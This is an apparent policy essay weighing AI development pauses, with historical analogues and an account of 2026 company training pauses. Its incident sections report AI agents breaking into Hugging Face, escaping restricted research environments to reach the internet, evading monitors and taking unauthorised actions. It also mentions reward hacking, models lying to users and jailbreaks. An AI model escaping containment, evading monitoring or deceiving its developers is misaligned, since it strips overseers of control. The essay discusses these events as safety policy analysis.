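Tens of thousands of people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only once there is scientific consensus and public buy-in. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe how governments could carry out such a prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI outperforms people at every task.

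Surveys like this could measure scientific consensus, and opinion polls could measure public support. For example, governments could treat the scientific condition as met once fewer than 5% of researchers gave such an answer. The statement does not set a figure, define whose opinion counts or name anyone to judge whether the conditions are met. A survey also measures only what researchers believe, and they could agree too early, perhaps because many of them work for AI companies. Or a minority could still disagree long after the evidence was good enough to act on.

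The phrase "not lifted before" also sets only a minimum for how long the prohibition must last. Governments could keep the prohibition after scientists and the public had agreed to end it and still be doing what the signatories asked.

PauseAI's requirement that "provably safe AI" be possible is much stricter. A proof would need an exact definition of the harms to rule out and a way to reason about a network of hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Present evaluation methods can only show that failures are rare under test conditions. If a model passes all of n independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, the tester needs about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result applies only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave differently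 when it recognises a test.

PauseAI would let authorities approve some training runs so that researchers could learn from larger systems. This partly answers the objection that a training pause prevents people from gathering the evidence needed to end it. The standard for approving a run would have to be lower than the standard for ending the pause. Otherwise, no run could qualify until its results were no longer needed. If safety research still fails, PauseAI suggests using other technologies to increase human intelligence, so the pause could last a very long time.

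The conditions for lifting a restriction must also specify how much development to allow at once. PauseAI notes that if AI chips' performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, it will be 16 times higher after ten years. PauseAI would therefore also pause relevant hardware research, to avoid a sudden jump in capability when governments lift the limits. An adaptive speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's would be another solution.

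Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a more detailed version of the halt. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of a council that governs the agreement and can adjust the thresholds.

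This proposal says who would decide when to lift the halt, but the condition for lifting it is still hard to test. The halt would last until people can develop superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They point out that users can trick today's models into producing forbidden material, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Developers could claim to have fixed these faults, and evaluators could test the claim. Passing those tests would probably not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

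The council could loosen the halt gradually as evidence came in. But if the United States and China both had to agree to a change, either could keep the halt in place for its own reasons. The limits would also weaken without any decision, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would restrict research on such algorithms, which would protect the limits but could slow some of the safety research needed to end the halt.

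If-then commitments instead let development continue until there is evidence of danger. A developer promises to put specified safeguards in place or stop if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to test for such abilities every three months or after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that accounts for better algorithms), whichever came first.

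Evaluation methods are better suited to commitments of this kind. Testers can check whether a model helps people carry out a cyberattack and whether attackers can get past its safeguards in a given time. However, if the tests miss a dangerous ability, development continues without restriction. The tests also have to detect the ability while the model is still safe enough to test. Dangerous abilities often improve together, which gives testers more chances to notice a warning but could also make several dangers arrive at once. The required safeguard may be assurance that a very capable model will not turn against its developers, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

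### The case for an indefinite term

An indefinite halt is easiest to defend when people cannot yet say what evidence of safety would look like. A fixed end date would lift the halt whether or not the danger had fallen. A precise condition written too soon could test the wrong thing, and developers might meet it with a system that is merely good at passing the test. PauseAI also argues that a time-limited pause could let less careful companies catch up and build unsafe AI once it ends. A conditional pause would still bind them.

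Some campaigners think people should stop AI first and decide later how to restart it, just as one would put out a house fire before planning the repairs. This is reasonable if the danger is immediate and drafting a condition for lifting the halt would delay it. But California's experience suggests that an indefinite halt may stay in place for decades if people disagree about restarting.

How much this matters depends on the probability of danger. In the running example, someone who puts it above 25% should support the halt even if it never ends. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. At that probability, the halt is worthwhile only if safe AI would meet the condition within about 13 years on average. If safe AI would take 20 years, p* is 14%. Scher and colleagues would probably say the example understates the harm, since they consider even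 a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000 instead of 1,000, p* for the 20-year halt falls to 6.7%.

A halt with no end date can still carry duties like those in Article 5.7. Governments could fund safety research during the halt, approve the limited training runs that research needs, and review the condition for lifting the halt every few years, making it more precise as researchers learn what to test. If a review found too little evidence of safety, the halt would continue rather than expire on an arbitrary date. Each review could also estimate the losses from the halt, including the benefits of the systems it prevented. California's agencies made no such estimate when they left nuclear power out of their models.

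## Whether AI pauses end when they should

Supporters of an indefinite halt accept that it may last for decades. People who want only a temporary pause need reason to believe that it would last long enough to do some good and then end. Past examples include a few government restrictions on particular uses of AI and several pauses that companies imposed on themselves.

### The case that a pause would become indefinite

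In the debate that followed the 2023 letter, one opponent of a long pause put the chance of an indefinite one at 10% to 50%. That meant legal restrictions with no predictable end date that hold back advanced AI for at least ten years longer than a free market would. Advanced AI meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. The opponent was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good. It could come about in three ways:

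1. Governments pass an indefinite ban at the outset because people fear AI as they now fear human cloning.
2. Governments impose a temporary pause and then extend it, as in Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 led to a complete phase-out.
3. Regulators keep adding requirements until hardly anyone can meet them. US companies may legally build nuclear plants, for example, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

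Officials might find it easier to extend a pause than to end it. If companies have to prove that their systems are safe, they may fail for decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. A longer pause would also lead to a bigger jump in capability when companies resumed training, and officials who foresaw the jump might postpone the restart. Groups with other reasons to oppose AI, such as workers who fear for their jobs, would help keep the pause in place.

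The estimate of 10% to 50% covers all three routes, so it is not the persistence risk of a temporary pause. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will try a temporary pause, and a 10% chance that they will try one and never end it. The persistence risk is then 10% / 50%, or 20%. In the running example, that risk raises the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a one-year pause from 5% to 18%.

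Earlier moratoria had different outcomes. Scientists resumed most recombinant DNA research within a year of halting it in 1974, while many countries' bans on human cloning have lasted for decades. The moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed, but in 1963 they signed a treaty that placed a lasting ban on all tests except those underground.

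### Why a pause might end too soon instead

AI could be so valuable that no pause would survive for long. A country that broke an international agreement might become far richer than the countries that kept it. Governments have tried for years without success to eliminate tax havens, which bring a country much smaller gains.

Enforcement would also become harder every year. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, and by one estimate, that many might eventually be enough to train an AI of human ability. A run of that size cost only about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban on chip production raised the price elevenfold, about a decade of further progress could bring it back down. Better algorithms would also lower the cost of training.

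The same opponent of a long pause concluded that only something like a global police state could keep one going for more than a few decades. One reply was that countries would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting such a state. If so, the difficulty of enforcing a pause is a reason to expect it to end, perhaps while AI is still dangerous.

But the two predictions are compatible, because careful countries could keep a pause in their laws for decades while others ignored it. Such a weakly enforced pause can be harder to justify than a permanent ban.

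Competition puts a tighter limit on a company that pauses alone. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead and much of its influence over how others build AI.

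A pause of a few months may be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. On this view, companies and governments are much more likely to pause too briefly than to pause forever.

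### Which failure matters more

Suppose the one-year pause in the running example lapses after six months, when researchers have finished few of the safeguards they were working on, and that it removes 2% of the risk instead of 10%. With the fixed costs assumed earlier, the lapsed pause costs 3.5 instead of 5, so its p* is 17.5%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Net benefit if the pause ends on time | If it lapses after six months | If it becomes permanent |
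|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | −1.5 | −120 |
| 30% | 25 | 2.5 | 40 |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% loses 6.5 units if the pause lapses early and 125 if it never ends. Someone who puts it at 30% loses 22.5 units if the pause lapses early but gains 15 if it never ends. This helps explain why critics of a pause worry that it will persist and supporters worry that it will end early, even when they agree on how likely each outcome is.

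A small chance that a pause becomes permanent can raise p*, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the pause, more than a large chance that it ends too early. A 10% chance of permanence raises p* as much as a chance of about 94% that the pause lapses early.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In late March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT unavailable there. The Garante objected that a fault had exposed some users' conversations and payment details, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

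The order had no fixed end date. About two weeks later the Garante published a list of changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on April 28. By then the company had explained more clearly how it used personal data, given people a way to object to their data being used in training, and started asking users to confirm their age. The Garante gave it until September to introduce a stronger age check. The block lasted four weeks because OpenAI could make the changes itself and the Garante let the service return before all of them were finished.

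*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used Italy's sudden block on ChatGPT to measure what people lost, comparing the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from evasion.

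The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because a short restriction can evidently help some of the people it affects, at least for a few days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a later study of more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

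Investors seem to have expected a larger loss. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu et al., 2023) found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed ones. Four weeks without ChatGPT seems unlikely to have cost a company that much. Investors may have feared a longer block or further restrictions, or the companies may have differed in other ways. If fear of a longer block explains the gap, the chance that a restriction will persist can do damage even when the restriction ends quickly.

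None of this measures the cost of halting the training of new models, because OpenAI continued its research, people elsewhere kept using ChatGPT, and Italians got the same product back a month later.

### Limits on facial recognition

US states and cities have restricted facial recognition for longer periods. Supporters feared that the software would lead police to arrest innocent people, since it made more mistakes with women and people with dark skin. They also feared that officials would use it to track people in public.

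| Restriction | Scope | Term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2020 | Police body cameras | Three years | Expired at the start of 2023, after a bill to make it permanent failed |
| Virginia, 2021 | Local and campus police | Until the legislature authorised use | The legislature allowed use, with conditions, from July 2022 |
| New Orleans, 2020 | City police | No end date | The city council allowed use for violent crimes in July 2022 |
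| Vermont, 2020 | All police | Until the legislature authorised use | The legislature added an exception for child exploitation cases in 2021 but kept the moratorium |
| New York, 2020 | Schools | At least until July 2022, pending a study | The state education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools in 2023 |

California's limit was the only one in the table set to expire automatically, and it ended on time. Legislators in Virginia and New Orleans had to vote to loosen theirs, and did so within two years. Police departments wanted the software, and in 2022 New Orleans had one of the highest murder rates in the country. Schools had a weaker case for using it. New York's study concluded that the risks might outweigh the benefits, and the state's moratorium on use in schools became a ban.

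These examples show that a moratorium can become permanent, but also that a powerful group that wants to use the technology can get it lifted. AI companies have far more money than police departments, so by this comparison an early end looks more likely than a permanent pause. However, police could resume using facial recognition within days, from suppliers that had kept improving it, whereas a long halt to AI training might weaken the companies that would otherwise campaign to end it.

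In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for one year. It hoped Congress would pass rules for the technology in that time. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

Amazon could afford to wait because sales to police were a tiny part of its business. In January 2024, journalists reported that the FBI had started a project that used Rekognition. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium, which it said covered police use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Outsiders could not judge that denial without knowing exactly what the moratorium covered and how the FBI used the software.

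### The training pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to announce that it had paused some of its training, and Anthropic followed within weeks.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training | Two weeks | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's decision |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Anthropic's decision |
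| OpenAI, from September 20 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI's decision, after tests and repairs |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, not an incident | Anthropic will decide in January 2027 at the earliest |

OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed part of the trouble on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The model may earn it in a way its developers did not intend, such as cheating on a test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI added monitoring meant to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes and automatically pause a model if they cannot resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic built a similar system,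 moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter with prompting the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed them but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", instead of companies deciding case by case when to slow down.

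OpenAI's August pause did not prevent another failure. On September 20, OpenAI stopped training again because one of its research models had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company may have restarted too early in August, but a longer pause would have helped only if staff had looked for that kind of error.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. According to the company's October 23 post, quoted in the Tribune, the agents got out, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

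Training and internal use resumed on October 1, but OpenAI did not publish this account until three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, had reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

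The 11-day pause was useful because OpenAI found weaknesses and repaired them. Engineers can block an escape route in days, but they might need years to find out how to train a model that would not try to escape. OpenAI did not make its restart depend on solving that problem.

### What Anthropic promised and what it did

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet it paused some training that summer and announced a longer delay in November.

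After giving up the pledge, the company stopped more often than the change of policy would suggest. The July incidents probably explain this better than any rule. A company that can drop a promise to stop can also drop a promise to stay stopped, so the history also weakens any argument that relies on a company's promises.

In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying the dangers then to running psychology experiments on bacteria. With current models, he thinks even an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

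In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced a much shorter delay. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

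According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has continued smaller experiments during the delay, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers who worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are moving too. The company is also training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

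Separately, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause lasts until the company improves the filters that detect misuse, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a software developer's blog. Anthropic had released updated versions of its most advanced models three weeks before the announcement.

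Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even if the true figure were a week, it would be a small part of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Moving staff to safety work may matter more than the postponement, but its effect is harder to measure.

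METR's findings also suggest that Anthropic has not slowed down much. Weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. AI did much of the work that made this faster improvement possible.

### How outsiders could check a company's pause

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Only Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. In a prospectus filed on October 26 for its public share sale, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

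Evaluators who work inside the company could check the dates and safeguards. Anthropic committed in September to give such evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI followed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company has fully kept the promise, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

Checking whether a company has stopped is also easier than checking whether it should restart. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would recognise this. Without a test agreed in advance, the decision is left to those with the most to lose from stopping.

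### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asks Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building ever more capable successors without human involvement or understanding. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

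Anthropic has adopted a version of this as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a new leading model, its staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research into more capable AI. The company itself decides which work belongs in each category.

Lifland modelled the effects both versions would have if companies applied them to every improvement in their models. The longer version would start in January 2027.

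| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from very wide ranges, but they suggest that a two-week wait before using any new model gains more time than a six-week delay to one training run, because the wait applies again to each new model. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

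This kind of wait probably costs little for the protection it provides, since companies could sell a new model while they waited. In the running example, a year without AI progress costs 5, so four months would cost about 1.7 if the cost is proportional to the delay. For its p* to match the one-year pause's 5%, the wait would then have to remove about 3.3% of the risk.

Required waits also carry a different risk of persisting. Each wait ends automatically, so officials do not have to prove that a model is safe before a company can use it. But the law requiring the waits could last indefinitely, and the agency could extend them from months to years. That would resemble the third route to an indefinite pause, in which regulators gradually tighten a rule until it works like a ban. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a maximum wait, though the agency would then have to let a company proceed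 even if officials had found a serious danger.

Amodei would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one possible system, in which companies would have to provide evidence of specific safety properties whenever a model reached a set level of capability. A company that couldn't do so might have to wait indefinitely. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his checkpoints could lead to one if no company knew how to pass the next checkpoint.

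On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in an essay that The Business Times covered in *‘Beyond our control’*. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### What voluntary pauses can show about a legal one

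The pauses of 2026 show that a large AI company can stop some of its most important work and restart it within weeks, and that engineers can use the time to find and fix security faults. This is evidence against the claim that any pause would be wasted, at least for problems engineers already know how to fix.

The developers' training pauses are much weaker evidence about persistence. Three have ended, but even if each had the same independent chance of becoming permanent, that chance could be 63% and all three would still end 5% of the time. The small number of cases matters less than how these pauses differ from a legal one. The companies chose when to stop, set their own conditions for restarting, lost money while they waited, and could resume without anyone else's agreement.

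Officials have an incentive to leave a pause in place. The public will blame them if they lift it and a disaster follows, but few people will know which medicines or inventions they missed because a pause lasted too long. Companies and their investors would push to end the pause, and the police departments that regained facial recognition show that such pressure can work. An AI disaster would make it much harder for any politician to support a restart, so the balance could change quickly.

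Voluntary pauses are also poor evidence of the losses a legal pause would cause. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the essay. Share prices would be a poor measure anyway, because a company that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals, while the public can still use the rivals' products. If the law stops every company, each has less to fear from the others, but the public loses more.

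The companies that paused were the ones most willing to, but a law would also bind companies that disagreed with it and had reason to hide their work. Enforcing it would require inspections that nobody has tried on this scale. To learn more from future pauses, governments could ask companies to publish their conditions for restarting before they stop, and let outside evaluators judge whether the companies have met them. If companies restarted on time even when the evaluators objected, that would be evidence that pauses end too soon. If evaluators kept asking for more after companies had met the published conditions, that would suggest a legal pause might be hard to end.

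## What is not restored when a restriction ends

After its 11-day pause in 2026, OpenAI could resume training with essentially the same staff and chips. A longer halt, or one imposed by law, might end on time and still leave people worse off than if it had never happened. It might also leave them no safer, if the danger returns as soon as it ends. A restriction's lasting losses and lasting protection need separate estimates because either can be large when the other is small.

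Some losses are mostly recovered after a restriction ends. If a company has to postpone $10 billion of sales by a year and its customers wait, it loses only the use of that money for a year, which is worth about $500 million at 5% interest. If the customers buy from a competitor instead, the company loses the whole $10 billion and perhaps their later orders, but society loses much less because the customers still get a product.

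Deaths caused by a delay are permanent. If a treatment would prevent 100,000 deaths a year and arrives a year late, about 100,000 people die whom it would have saved. Faster research after the halt might bring the next treatment forward, but that would save different people. A company can sometimes rebuild a research team or regain a technical lead, but doing so costs money. Studies of earlier restrictions give some idea of how often this happens.

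### Stem-cell research in the United States

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with money from other sources. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American research suffered. They took 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them, separating those by US-based authors from the rest. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. This comparison accounted for the general spread of science to other countries.

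Relative to research elsewhere, American follow-on work was 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, but only 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The 25 leading US universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Leading universities could raise private money more easily. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Work with foreign partners also fell less than work by Americans alone.

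Returning to the normal rate of research did not replace the missing papers. Assuming equal expected output each year, the shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to almost three years of American follow-on research. Scientists abroad may have made some of the same discoveries, so the world probably lost less than the United States did. The method also does not count scientists who started new lines of work that did not build on the 16 papers.

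The data end in 2007, two years before President Barack Obama lifted the limits, so the study shows a recovery during the restriction, not after it. Scientists recovered by finding other funding and working with other countries. An AI pause that left similar routes open would do less lasting damage to research but would also give less protection. Closing them would probably cause research to fall further, and the stem-cell figures cannot show how quickly AI research would then recover.

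### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 led Japan to shut down all its reactors by May 2012. They had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity. Power companies burned more coal and gas, electricity prices rose, and the government asked people to use less power.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used the price increases to estimate that about 1,280 people died between 2011 and 2014 because they heated their homes less in very cold weather. The estimate covered cities with 28% of Japan's population, and the paper concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. That comparison is fragile because it used a count of 1,232 deaths from the accident, mostly linked to the evacuation, and Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300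 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster. But an estimate of cold-weather deaths for the whole country would also be higher than 1,280. The abstract of the 2021 published version leaves the comparison out.

A different objection is that higher prices caused only a small part of the fall in electricity use. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) puts that share at 10% to 30%. The rest came mainly from government campaigns and social pressure. The government set regional targets for saving up to 15% of summer electricity and advised households to use fans or set their air conditioners to 28°C.

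Regions that had relied more on nuclear power generally had higher targets, so He and Tanaka could compare how dangerous hot days were across regions and years. Deaths on hot days rose more where the targets were higher, mainly among people over 65. At the average target of 8.2%, a day above 30°C led to 49% more ambulance calls for heatstroke than it would have without a target. Including deaths in the two months after extreme temperatures, they estimate that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year.

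These deaths are a permanent loss from the shutdown, but some could have been avoided even with the reactors closed. The government had to cut electricity demand quickly, but it could still have told old people to keep their air conditioning on. A restriction imposed in a hurry may therefore do more permanent harm than the same restriction imposed after a few months' preparation.

The financial loss was also disputed. The Japanese government estimated that the extra fuel cost 3.6 trillion yen in the 2013 financial year. Japan Renewable Energy Foundation's *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?* (2014) reduced this to 2.4 trillion because people had used less electricity, then to 1.6 trillion by excluding the effects of higher gas prices and a weaker yen, which had other causes. The foundation promotes renewable energy, but its point about fuel prices is reasonable.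 The 1.2 trillion yen it deducted for lower electricity use is less clearly a saving, because some of the reduction came from people going without air conditioning on hot days, which raised the death rate.

Japanese households did not immediately get cheap electricity back when imported coal and gas became cheaper. Electricity prices instead rose, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Japan's electricity prices rising or stable despite recent fuel cost changes* (2016). The first reactor restarted under new safety standards in August 2015, but by the end of 2024 only 14 of the 54 that Japan had before the accident had restarted. Owners had permanently closed 21, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants.

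### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European research on genetically modified crops also did not return when a restriction ended. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998, and in 1999 several governments said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The halt ended in 2004, after those rules took effect.

Much of the research had stopped by then. In 2003 the European Commission reported that applications for field trials of genetically modified organisms had fallen by 76% since 1998. In a survey, 61% of private-sector respondents said they had cancelled research projects on these organisms in the previous four years. Their reasons included legal uncertainty and weak consumer demand. Field trials never returned to their late-1990s level.

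The case of the German chemicals company BASF shows how long the effects could last. BASF received approval to grow a genetically modified potato in 2010, more than a decade after first applying. In 2012 it stopped developing genetically modified crops for the European market and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, because too many European consumers, farmers and politicians opposed the technology. European farmers still grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, a type of maize approved in 1998.

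This evidence is weaker than the stem-cell study because it has no comparison group. Many Europeans disliked these crops before the halt, and activists destroyed field trials, so companies might have left anyway. The halt may also have increased the dislike by suggesting the crops were dangerous. A similar change in opinion during an AI pause could prevent companies from recovering even after it ended.

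### American chips in China

The clearest AI example is the United States' October 2022 ban on exporting the most advanced AI chips to China. The government wanted to slow China's military and AI development, and it set no end date for the controls. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, designed weaker versions that it could still sell there, and the government later restricted some of those too.

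In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, the best chip that Nvidia could then sell in China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. The government changed its mind in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

The sales did not come back. Chinese officials questioned whether the chips were secure and discouraged companies from buying them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025. That month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang was campaigning against the controls at the time, but the sales figures support his general claim.

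In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department issued rules for this in January 2026. In late February, Nvidia had earned nothing from these sales under the new rules, did not know whether China would let the chips in, and left Chinese data centres out of its revenue forecast.

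Nvidia could make up much of the lost revenue elsewhere, because customers in other countries wanted more chips than it could supply. Its position in China was harder to recover. The controls had given Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and the Chinese government a reason to keep supporting those suppliers after the controls loosened.

If China becomes able to make enough good chips, the United States also cannot slow China's AI development much by stopping sales again. A temporary restriction can therefore leave a government less able to impose an effective one later.

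The Chinese market is a poor guide to what would happen after a joint pause, because Huawei could expand while the restriction stopped Nvidia but not its Chinese competitors. If every AI developer stopped, none could take customers from the others during the pause. But the companies with the most cash and chips might still end the pause in a stronger position, since a small company with no other product could run out of money. The uneven recovery of American universities after 2001 suggests this concern is realistic.

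### Why some losses last

In these cases, lifting the legal restriction was rarely enough to restore the activity. Japanese power companies needed to meet new standards, seed companies needed willing farmers and consumers, and Nvidia needed Chinese buyers. A forecast of recovery from an AI pause has to account for what the other people recovery depends on will do during the pause.

| Loss | Can people recover it? | What makes it permanent |
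|---|---|---|
| Postponed sales | Mostly, if customers wait | Customers switch to another supplier |
| A research team | Often, if it stays together | Scientists move abroad or change fields |
| A technical lead | Only if competitors stop too, or make mistakes | A competitor continues and gains customers, data and experience |
| Lives that a treatment would have saved | No | It is permanent from the start |

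These losses grow at different rates as the halt gets longer. Deaths from a delayed treatment rise roughly in proportion to the delay. A company can pay an idle research team for a few months, but after a year or two many of the researchers will have found other work, so most of that loss may come late. A company can lose its lead very early, because leading AI companies are often only a few months apart.

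Whether losing a technical lead should count as a loss depends on whose interests the government considers. If a careful company loses its lead to another careful company, its investors lose money but the public may hardly notice, whereas the public is in more danger if a careless company takes the lead. That added danger should lower e, the share of the risk that the restriction removes, as well as count toward the restriction's cost.

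It is also easy to count the same loss twice. If the cost of the pause, C, already includes the deaths from a one-year delay, the lasting loss, F, should not include them again. A permanent loss of income needs similar care, because an estimate may already include its effects in later years.

### What protection remains

A halt directly protects people only while it lasts. If nothing else has changed by the time development resumes, people have gained some time, which is valuable, but the danger is no smaller.

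Lasting protection comes from what people build or learn during the halt. Japan created a new nuclear regulator in 2012, and its 2013 standards required better defences against earthquakes, tsunamis and the loss of power. Reactors had to meet these standards to restart, so some protection outlasted the shutdown. Europe's rules on labelling and tracing genetically modified crops also outlasted its halt on approvals.

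Strict safety rules that remain after a restriction ends can cause lasting losses. Some Japanese power companies closed old reactors because meeting the new standards would have been too expensive, and Europe's strict rules gave seed companies another reason to leave. A government that ends an AI pause but keeps strict safety rules should expect some companies not to return. This may be desirable if those companies could not operate safely, but the absence of their products still counts as a loss.

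### The overhang argument

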